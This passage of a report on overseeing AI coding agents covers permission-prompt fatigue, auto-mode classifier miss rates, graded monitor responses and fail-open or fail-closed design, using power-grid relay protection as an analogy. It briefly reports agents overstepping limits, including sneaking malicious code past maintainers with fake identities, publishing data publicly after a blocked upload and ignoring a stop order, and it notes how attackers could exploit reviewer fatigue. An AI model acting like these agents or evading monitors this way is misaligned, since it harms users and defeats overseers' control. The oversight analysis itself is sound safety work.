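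Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work, so this was not an experiment.

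### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. A high approval rate is weak evidence of that on its own, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of actions if 1 in 100 were harmful.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything, though some of those rejections must be a normal way of revising a plan. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used the mode that bypasses all checks. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in that mode.

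*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from a tired user's approvals would therefore learn the wrong permissions.

### Independent evidence

Human reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, and allowed 94.1%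 of the necessary actions.

Several differences probably contributed. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. More than a third of the 18 prompts concerned overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers encountered a single dangerous command, and people tend to overlook things they rarely find. Long deliberation doesn't explain the better performance of Yan's participants, who spent only about eight seconds on each action.

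In a second group, a model chose which actions to refer to the participant. It referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach, and participants approved those seven 46% of the time. If the model had blocked all ten, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three of the 11 necessary actions. Like auto mode's second stage, referring a flagged action to a person reduces false blocks but can also undo a correct detection.

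A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreach. Most of their rules were "ask", which sent the decision back to them, and they then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% for the people who saw all 18 prompts. Prompt fatigue can't explain the higher approval rate, because the rules had cut the prompts to about 11. The comparison is somewhat unreliable because Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment.

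Some of these approvals weren't really mistakes either. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it. Among participants who decided on each action themselves, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

Developers describe similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used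 agents. The data are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent developers in general, but the respondents were describing their own work.

Some prompts also give even an alert user too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). In one such prompt, the agent requested permission to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

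*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a monitor that refers more and more actions to a reviewer who tires. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 cases, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the monitor referred everything. Referring 64% of actions reduced that to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when judging the dangerous ones. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, which gets it approved about 40% of the time when the monitor refers 88% of routine actions.

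The simulation involved no human reviewers, and the shape of its result follows from its assumptions. Those assumptions may overstate human reliability, because the simulated reviewer's worst reliability is 20%, while Anthropic's testers managed only 17% early in a session.

Reviewers in other fields also rely too heavily on automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in aviation and task monitoring in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had not flagged. The size of this automation bias varies with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. The bias matters wherever people review a classifier's decisions. Anthropic's testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, and people who knew that a classifier had already approved a command might catch even fewer.

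### Which decisions a person can review

The entries in this table are rough estimates for a company that runs many agents.

| Decision | Time until the effect is irreversible | Volume | When a person can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text streamed to a user | Under a second, because the user reads it as it appears | Thousands of replies a day | Only after |
| Tool calls | A fraction of a second to hours after the command starts | Thousands a day | Before, for the few that a monitor holds back; after, for the rest |
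| Payments | Seconds for an instant transfer, days for some other kinds | Tens to thousands a day | Before, if the operator holds large or unusual ones |
| Production changes | Seconds if data is lost, hours if the old version is still available | A few to dozens a day | Before, and during a gradual rollout |
| Plans | No effect until the agent acts | A few per session | Before |
| Deployment of a model | Immediate if the company publishes the weights, otherwise days or weeks | A few a year | Before, and during a staged release |

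*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Approving each decision gives the most control but turns into rubber-stamping at high volume. Watching depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing overall results scales well but reveals individual harms late. The same source recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value. In the table, individual approval suits plans and model deployments but not most tool calls.

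### Making a fast decision slow enough

An operator can sometimes move a decision to a slower row of that table by changing how the action takes effect.

A holding period delays the effect of an action the agent has already requested. For example, some email programs wait 30 seconds before sending, and some banks delay the first transfer to a new payee. The hold has to last longer than the longest gap between reviewers' shifts plus the time needed to clear the queue. If reviewers work from nine to five on weekdays, that gap is 64 hours, so a 24-hour hold would release a Friday evening payment on Saturday before anyone had seen it. The operator could instead have payments canceled if they are still unreviewed when the hold ends, so that the system fails closed.

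A needless hold usually does less harm than a false block, so the threshold for holding should be lower. If a miss is as bad as 99 false blocks and a needless hold is a tenth as bad as a false block, holding is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 0.1%, compared with 1% for blocking. But someone has to read every held case, so the volume test limits how low the threshold can go.

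A staging area lets the agent work on a copy, and a person reviews the result before it replaces the original. Auto mode relies on a version of this when it allows edits inside the project folder without checking them. Staging can turn 200 edits into one decision, although that decision takes longer. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

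Undo gives reviewers more time after an action. A storage system can keep deleted files for 30 days, or take a snapshot before each risky command, so that a reviewer who notices the damage a week later can still repair it. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable, which would help users save their attention for the ones that aren't. Undo and staging don't help with leaks. Once a customer list has left the company, no snapshot can bring it back, so the decision has to come before the data is sent.

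Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, made before the AI acts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give a reviewer the most information, but most approval prompts in real products show only a one-line command.

A plan protects the user only if something checks that the agent keeps to it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and kept going when she told it to stop. A blocking monitor could compare each tool call with the approved plan and ask the user again when the agent departs from it. This might also help with auto mode's most common kind of miss, in which the classifier accepts vague words as consent. An approved plan that names the branches to delete is a much clearer record of consent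 than a request to "clean up old branches".

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which most coding agents probably are not. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They also need a stop button or similar way to halt the system in a safe state.

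Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an operator could meet the requirement by having a person watch the system and intervene. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

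The article sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per reviewer, so an operator has to apply the two tests itself. A stop button is of little use if the action finishes before anyone can press it. The article's only requirement on automation bias is that the design enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of incidents were less careful with approvals, although knowing about incidents isn't the same as knowing about one's own bias.

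None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

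### Keeping approval for high-stakes actions

Human approval can still be useful for high-stakes actions, despite the poor results for permission prompts. These actions are rare enough for a reviewer to read each one properly, and the person who gave the task often knows things that no monitor does, such as which database still matters. Human judgment has also stopped a serious attack. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent in a July 2026 test tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for approval, but a human maintainer refused. The institute added that the margin was narrow in several cases.

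Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each tool call when he works on live infrastructure. Engineers at two other companies keep control of messages to other people. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

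Companies may also be growing more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% let agents make some production changes with only automated checks or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect a different set of respondents.

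Whether such a review is worth its cost depends heavily on how many harmful changes the reviewer catches. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and spends five minutes on each production change, and 1 in 1,000 of the changes that pass the classifier is harmful. If the engineer catches 60% of the harmful changes, roughly the rate in Yan's study, the review pays for itself when a harmful change costs more than about $14,000. If the engineer catches 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's study, a harmful change has to cost more than about $61,000. Losing a production database could easily cost more than that, so reviewing production changes may be worthwhile even if the engineer misses most of the harmful ones.

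High stakes alone don't seem to make people read more carefully. The 65 developers in the survey who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other respondents did. But developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. An operator that keeps human approval for its riskiest actions should therefore show the reviewer what the action will change and whether it can be undone, and keep routine prompts out of the same queue.

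## Graded responses and backup protection

Besides stopping an action or asking a person about it, a monitor can log the action, warn the agent, refuse a single step or, at the extreme, halt every agent at once. Protection engineers grade their responses in much the same way, with back-up relays that give the primary ones time to act first.

### Zones and delays on a transmission line

Many transmission lines have distance relays, which divide the measured voltage by the measured current. The result, called impedance, is lower when the short circuit is closer to the relay, so it indicates how far away the fault is. A distance relay typically has three settings, called zones, and zones with a longer reach have a longer delay. The reaches and delays below come from GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Distance Relays*, another chapter of the 1950s textbook. The total times, which include the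 time the breaker takes to open, come from *Cybersecurity for Distance Relay Protection* (McDermott, Doty and colleagues, 2020).

| Zone | Typical reach | Deliberate delay | Total time to clear a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80–90% of the relay's own line | None | About 5 cycles (0.08 seconds) |
| 2 | The whole line and at least 20% of the next | 0.2–0.5 seconds | About 25 cycles (0.4 seconds) |
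| 3 | Past the end of the next line, where possible | 0.4–1.0 seconds | 60–90 cycles (1–1.5 seconds) |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end because a relay's measurements aren't exact enough to reliably distinguish a fault just before the far substation from one just beyond it. If zone 1 covered the whole line, the relay would sometimes trip immediately for a fault on the next line. When zone 1 covers 80% of the line from each end, both ends respond immediately only to faults in the middle 60%. If the fault is near one end, the breaker at the other end opens after the zone 2 delay, unless the relays exchange signals.

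For a fault just past the far substation, the next line's relay should trip in its zone 1. The first line's relay also detects the fault, in its zone 2, but has to wait for the nearer relay to operate and its breaker to open, and then a little longer for its own reading to drop back. This wait is the coordination interval. Engineers commonly allow 8 to 12 cycles, or 18 to 24 if breaker-failure protection on the next line should also have time to work. Zone 3 has to wait longer still so that the next line's zone 2 can operate first.

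If the interval is too short, two lines trip where one would have been enough. An interval that is too long lets the fault do more damage, and McDermott and colleagues list wildfires, damaged transformers and temporary faults that become permanent as examples. They also simulated a generator in an artificial model of the Texas grid. The generator's first swing was 12.5 degrees when the fault cleared in zone 1 time. When the fault cleared in zone 2 time, the swing was 27.2 degrees and the generator was barely stable.

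Utilities accept the long zone 3 delay because the relay is a last resort. Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues write that it has traditionally served as remote backup when relays, breakers, instrument transformers or batteries fail at a neighbouring substation.

### Checking that a stop has worked

Sometimes the relay works but the breaker doesn't open. Elizondo de la Garza (2000), in *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, describes how breaker-failure protection deals with this:

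1. The relay orders the breaker to open, and a timer starts.
2. A detector checks whether fault current is still flowing. If the current stops, the timer stops too.
3. If the timer runs out first, the scheme trips all the neighbouring breakers needed to isolate the fault.

In his example, the relay takes 20 milliseconds and the breaker should open within another 60. The check and the extra trip signal then take another 20, and the neighbouring breakers take 60. These steps add up to 160 milliseconds, although he gives the total as 180. Either total is much shorter than zone 3's delay.

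A broken timer can make this protection cause unnecessary trips. If the timer's contacts are stuck closed, the neighbouring breakers open as soon as a fault occurs, even when the intended breaker is about to clear it. Elizondo de la Garza calls such a defect a hidden failure, because nobody notices it until another event exposes it.

An operator of AI agents can check its stop orders in the same way. After ordering a session to end, it can watch for further commands from that session. If any appear after a set interval, it can revoke the agent's credentials or cut the agent's machine off from the network. The interval has to be longer than the first stop normally takes. OpenAI's central halt can take up to 35 seconds, so a backup set to 10 seconds would sometimes cut off machines that were about to stop anyway. The operator also needs to test this backup, since a defect could otherwise stay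 hidden until an emergency.

### How backup relays spread the 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, northern Ohio lost several transmission lines, at first because lines touched untrimmed trees. Their power shifted to the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped the 345 kV line between Sammis and Star, although there was no fault. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the voltage was low. High current and low voltage both reduce the impedance a relay measures, so the overload produced the same reading as a distant short circuit.

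This trip pushed still more power onto other lines. In the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach just as far. Some of these zone 2 relays had no deliberate delay. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down, and tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

All of these relays operated according to their settings. Investigators from the two countries concluded that the relays hadn't caused the blackout but had greatly widened and accelerated it. Without those trips, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for 20 to 30 minutes before they sagged into something. One Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes at 160–180% of its normal rating. Operators might have used those extra minutes to save the rest of the grid by disconnecting some customers.

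Fast trips also helped contain the blackout. Two long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped early, which helped separate the failing part of the grid from areas to the south and west that mostly kept their power.

The danger was well known by then. GE Vernova's textbook chapter warns that no zone should reach so far that the relay operates under any load condition. In February 2004 NERC told utilities to review their zone 3 settings on all lines of 230 kV and above. A binding rule came six years later, when FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved PRC-023-1, which gives specific criteria for setting relays that respond to load. One criterion is that a line's relays must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating.

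An AI operator could make a similar mistake by basing a broad response on a crude count. The hypothetical company from the earlier examples would have about 40 false blocks on a normal day. A faulty classifier update that raised the false-block rate from 0.4% to 2% would produce about 200. If the company halted all agents at 100 denials a day, it would stop them all even though the agents hadn't changed. If it suspended only the agents with the most denials and gave their work to others, the agents that took over might reach the limit next.

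The relay rule suggests setting any such trigger well above the highest count that busy but normal operation produces. It would be safer to also require evidence of harm, such as a person confirming that a few of the denials were correct.

### Seven responses to a suspicious agent

Grid operators also grade their responses by how bad the situation is. When generation falls short of demand, the frequency drops below its normal 60 Hz. At the time of the blackout, automatic systems generally began disconnecting customers at 59.3 Hz and disconnected more as the frequency fell. The last step came just above 57.5 Hz, the frequency at which the generators' own protection would shut them down. Operators can easily reconnect customers, but they may need days to restore a grid that has lost its generators.

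The table below applies the expected-cost rule to seven responses to an AI agent, replacing the cost of a miss with the additional harm each response prevents. All values are invented, and the unit is the cost of one needless denial.

| Response | Cost if needless | Additional harm prevented | Suspicion required | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the action in detail | 0.001 | 1, through faster repair | 0.1% | Yes, by deleting the log |
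| Warn the agent | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5% | Mostly, though the warning may still influence the agent |
| Deny one action, with a reason | 1 | 99 | 1% | Yes, by allowing a retry |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 10 | 190 | 5% | Yes, by restoring access |
| Pause for a person | 20 | 180 | 10% | Yes, except for the lost time |
| End the session | 100 | 300 | 25% | Partly: saved files survive, but unfinished work may not |
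| Halt all agents | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% | Partly: jobs can restart, but missed deadlines remain |

A warning prevents only about a tenth as much harm as a denial, but it is worthwhile at half the suspicion because a needless warning causes so little disruption. Reversibility matters for the same reason, since a needless pause wastes only the time until someone lifts it, while needlessly ending the session can also destroy work.

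The percentages in the table concern three different questions. For the first three responses, the question is whether one action is harmful; for the next three, whether the agent will go on to do harm; and for the last, whether many agents have the same problem. A monitor's 95% confidence that one command is harmful therefore doesn't by itself justify halting the other agents.

The monitor doesn't have to try the responses in order. A relay trips in zone 1 without delay when the fault is clearly on its own line, and a monitor should likewise deny an irreversible command at once instead of issuing a warning first.

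Auto mode's handling of subagents (agents to which the main agent gives part of the work) shows how a response can be matched to the amount of work it would waste. The classifier checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and can deny it. When the results come back, the classifier checks the subagent's whole history in case planted instructions misled the subagent along the way, but this second check can only add a warning to the results. A denial at the start wastes very little, while discarding the results could waste all of the subagent's work.

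Another kind of grading depends on what the operator already knows about a request. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI uses its own coding agent, Codex. The agent can reach expected internet destinations freely, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't reach those that OpenAI has ruled out.

### What happens after auto mode denies an action

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block, and the session continues. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code stops the agent and brings in the user, who then approves actions by hand. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends instead.

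Anthropic says that a false block usually requires only one retry. This matters in long sessions, where false blocks add up. If each of 500 checked actions has a 0.4% chance of a false block, there is an 87% chance of at least one, so a design that ended the session at the first denial would cut most such sessions short. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions in ordinary use at the software company Gusto include a denial, counting both correct and false ones.

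The less harm a false block does, the stricter the monitor can be. Suppose a miss does as much harm as 1,000 needless retries, and needlessly ending a session does as much as 100. If a denial leads only to a retry, blocking is worthwhile when the probability that an action is harmful exceeds about 0.1%. If a denial ends the session, that threshold rises to about 9%, and the monitor would have to let through many more harmful actions.

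OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer in Codex, a second agent that checks actions and gives its reasons when it refuses one. Codex then tells the main agent to continue only with a materially safer alternative, or else to stop and ask the user. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks, and that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode. OpenAI reported separately that, in its internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after a denial in more than half of cases. A denial therefore usually leads only to a retry, but it probably causes more disruption in a substantial minority of cases.

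An agent that hits an obstacle may also try something more dangerous. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied that attempt and asked the user what to do. This is why both companies tell the agent not to work around a denial and also cap the number of denials.

Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews within a single turn (the work that follows one message from the user), while auto mode's limit of twenty denials covers the whole session. In a session with 5,000 checked actions, a false-block rate of 0.4% would produce about twenty false blocks, enough to reach auto mode's limit even if the agent attempted nothing harmful. Those blocks would be too spread out to reach either of Codex's limits. But an agent that attempted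 something harmful in every tenth action, and was denied each time, would reach auto mode's limit after about 200 actions and might never reach Codex's limits. An operator could use both kinds of limit, with a higher total for longer sessions.

How often the limit of three blocks in a row interrupts harmless work depends on how closely false blocks are related. If they were independent, about one action in 16 million would start a run of three. But a retry often resembles the action the classifier just refused. If each retry had a 50% chance of another false block, a quarter of first false blocks would lead to an interruption, or roughly one per 1,000 checked actions. At a 10% chance, it would be one in 25,000. Operators should therefore measure how often harmless retries are blocked, along with the overall false-block rate.

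The person who takes over after three denials may be a weaker safeguard than the classifier, as Anthropic's paid testers were. People may pay more attention to a prompt that follows three denials than to a routine one, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence on this. Showing the user what the agent attempted and why the classifier refused it would help keep the next approval request from looking routine.

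### Hard denials

By August 2026 Anthropic had added hard denials to auto mode. These are actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own rules.

Hard denials apply regardless of consent, so they address auto mode's most common kind of miss, in which the classifier mistakes vague words for consent. But the classifier still has to recognise the operation, and in Anthropic's March test it missed some attempts to send sensitive data out.

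A false block also does more harm here, because the user can't resolve it by explaining. Operators should reserve hard denials for actions that are very harmful when wrong and rarely necessary. If users run into them often, some will turn off auto mode and leave it off.

### When the monitor itself breaks down

When a relay fails or a battery goes flat, the power line usually stays in service, because the breaker opens only when it receives a signal. In AI oversight, this would be called failing open. Utilities can accept it because other relays back up the failed one, and because disconnecting a line every time the protection system itself failed would cause many outages.

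Some relay designs have a backup instead of simply failing one way or the other. McDermott and colleagues note that if the signal between the two ends of a line disappears, relays in the permissive designs fall back on their local distance zones. Faults near one end then take longer to clear, but the line is still protected.

Whether an AI monitor should fail open or fail closed depends on the action. While the monitor is down, the operator knows only the base rate of harmful actions. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, holding an action until the monitor recovers is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 9,999 times as much harm as the hold. Suppose a short hold does a tenth as much harm as a false block, and a miss does as much harm as 99 false blocks. The ratio is then 990, so the system should fail open. For an action that could do as much harm as 10,000 false blocks, the ratio is 100,000,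 so the system should fail closed.

This calculation assumes that breakdowns are unrelated to what the agent is doing, which may be wrong. Vaughan (2026), in *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, lists three causes of breakdown in Codex's reviewer: the network connection fails, the reviewer's answer is cut off, or a session grows too long for the reviewer to process. An agent can cause the last of these, deliberately or not. If harm were twenty times as common when the monitor fails, the required ratio would drop from 9,999 to about 500, and the ordinary action in the example should be held too.

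The table gives reasonable defaults for a company whose agents are seldom harmful.

| Action | If the monitor doesn't answer | What should back it up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching ordinary files | Fail open | A log for later review |
| Editing files in a project folder | Fail open | Version control or a snapshot |
| Running an unfamiliar command | Fail closed, then retry the monitor | A sandbox, then a person |
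| Deleting production data, making payments, sending data out | Fail closed | A person with independent information, and limits on the agent's credentials |
| Continuing an operation that is dangerous to interrupt | Finish or roll back to a safe state, then fail closed | A recovery procedure prepared in advance |

The last row covers operations such as database migrations, which can do more damage if the system stops them halfway. Operators should identify these operations and require the monitor to approve the whole procedure before it begins.

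Operators can also vary the default with conditions. Pond and colleagues suggest that a line's relays could switch between favouring security (in the protection sense) and favouring dependability as grid conditions change. Similarly, an oversight system could fail open for a command on a disposable test machine and fail closed for the same command in production.

Deployed coding agents respond in different ways when their monitor is unavailable. Claude Code starts a session in manual mode if auto mode would normally be used but isn't available, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. This is formally fail-closed, because nothing that needs permission runs without a person's approval, but it may work more like failing open when users approve almost everything. At the rates in Anthropic's study, people would let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier.

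Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and includes a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. After a denial the agent should look for a safer method, but after a timeout it can reasonably submit the same action again. Vaughan writes that users of Codex's terminal interface couldn't distinguish timeouts from denials until a fix in April 2026.

Counting timeouts as denials could also trigger the wider responses. A network failure lasting three checks would then interrupt every agent using the reviewer, even if no harmful action had occurred, much as overloaded power lines tripped in 2003 without a fault. Timeouts should have their own counter, which alerts the people who maintain the monitor.

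A second model on the same servers is a poor backup for the reviewer because both would probably time out together. Sandboxes, network rules and read-only credentials don't depend on a model's answer. In addition to network rules, OpenAI requires Codex to run inside a sandbox that limits where it can write files. If the reviewer stops responding, those limits can still contain much of the damage, though they can't distinguish harmful edits from useful ones in a folder where the agent can write.

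## Measuring both error rates and resetting the monitor

An operator needs to know both a monitor's miss rate and its false-block rate to choose its threshold, combine it with other monitors or grade its responses. The false-block rate is usually far easier to measure.

### Why misses go uncounted

False blocks are easier to find than misses. The software logs each denial, the agent retries or the user complains, and someone can review the log later. A miss appears in the same log as an approved action. If the agent deleted a table that people use, somebody will probably notice within hours, but if it copied a customer list to an outside server, perhaps nobody ever will.

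Electrical protection engineers have an advantage in detecting missed interventions, because a fault that a relay fails to clear keeps drawing current until another device disconnects it, and nearby relays record the event.

Automated monitors also miss many problems that people later report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of production incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. These incidents weren't specifically harmful actions by agents, and the total excludes any that nobody noticed.

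### Planted cases, later review and incident reports

An operator can plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor lets through, as Anthropic did with the commands in its study of paid testers. The operator can create as many cases as they want and knows in advance that each one is harmful. But the planted actions may be easier or harder to recognise than the ones real agents attempt.

A slower, better-informed reviewer can also re-examine a sample of approved actions. A random sample is inefficient. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful and the monitor misses 17% of them, about one approved action in 59,000 is a miss, so finding ten would take almost 600,000 reviews.

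The operator can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are more common, which in auto mode is among the actions that the fast filter flagged and the reasoning check then cleared. At the error rates Anthropic measured, about one in 7,800 of these would be a miss, compared with one in 139,000 of the actions that the filter passed. The operator still has to sample the second group and weight the results. If it reviews every action in the first group and 1% of the second, each miss it finds in the second group counts as 100. Six misses in the first group and one in the second would give an estimate of 106 misses, 100 of them from a single case.

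Incident reports offer a third way to estimate the miss rate. The operator collects harmful actions that were discovered independently of the monitor, then runs the monitor on them. Anthropic's set of 52 real cases is one example. Anthropic says the set is small because Claude first has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and then someone has to capture and label it. People presumably notice the more obvious cases, which may also be the easiest for a classifier to catch. If so, this method underestimates the miss rate.

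### How precise the 17% figure is

The classifier missed nine of the 52 cases, or 17.3%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true miss rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For an observed rate p in n cases it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.173 and n = 52, the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%.

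Halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many cases. To estimate the rate to within three percentage points, Anthropic would need roughly 600 real cases. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its agents would have to take about six million actions to produce that many.

The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that Anthropic's employees use the agent differently from other people.

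### Auto mode's miss rates on different tests

Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. The intervals in this table are Wilson intervals, except the one for the 142 ambiguous actions, which the researchers calculated themselves.

| Test | Harmful cases | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases of agents exceeding their authority | 52 | 17% | 9–30% |
| Synthetic attempts to send sensitive data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4–7% |
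| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | 9–13% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before Anthropic hardened the classifier | Not published | 12% | – |
| Apollo Research's attacks, afterwards | Not published | 7% | – |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | 142 | 81% | 74–87% |
| Ambiguous tasks, only actions that reached the classifier | 91 | 70% | 60–79% |

The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 prompts for four routine jobs: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. In each prompt the user's aim was clear, but the exact target, the extent of the action or its risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 142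 of them went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode blocked 27 of those and let 115 through.

Some of these misses were classifier errors, and others were actions that auto mode never checked. The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't check, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the unauthorised actions. In many of these cases, the usual command-line tool was unavailable, so the agent edited the underlying files instead. Agents with working tools would probably do this less often.

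The classifier misjudged the other 64 missed actions. It blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. This is much worse than a high miss rate alone, which an operator could fix by lowering the threshold. But the prompts were deliberately difficult, and the test took place before Anthropic gave the classifier more context.

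Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between the 81% and 17% miss rates to different workloads and don't see the figures as contradictory. A miss rate is an average over kinds of harmful action, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a classifier misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands, 17% of ordinary overreach and 81% of ambiguous cases. If 70% of the harmful actions by an operator's agents are clearly dangerous commands, 20% are ordinary overreach and 10% are ambiguous, the overall miss rate is about 19%. If the shares are 30%, 20% and 50%, the same classifier misses about 47%. Operators should therefore record a miss rate for each kind of harmful action and weight it by how common that kind is among their own agents' harmful actions.

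Some tests measure the agent and its monitor together. Anthropic reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly every attempt without the classifier, the result is little evidence of how many harmful actions the classifier would have missed.

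### From actions to sessions

Users experience false blocks by the session. If each checked action has a false-block rate f, and false blocks are independent, the chance of at least one in a session with n checked actions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic measured, the chance of at least one false block in a session is about 4% for 10 checked actions, 33% for 100 and 98% for 1,000. To keep 95% of sessions with 500 checked actions free of false blocks, an operator would need a rate of about 1 in 10,000, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's.

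The formula overstates the share of affected sessions when false blocks cluster. If false blocks came in runs of three, only about 12% of sessions with 100 actions would contain one, though each of those sessions would be more frustrating.

Clustering may be one reason only about 10% of Gusto's sessions include a denial. If false blocks occurred independently on 0.4% of checked actions, that share would imply sessions of only about 26 checked actions, even if every denial were false. Gusto's sessions could also be short, or its false-block rate could be lower. An operator would have to count blocks per session to find out.

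### When a correct alarm doesn't help

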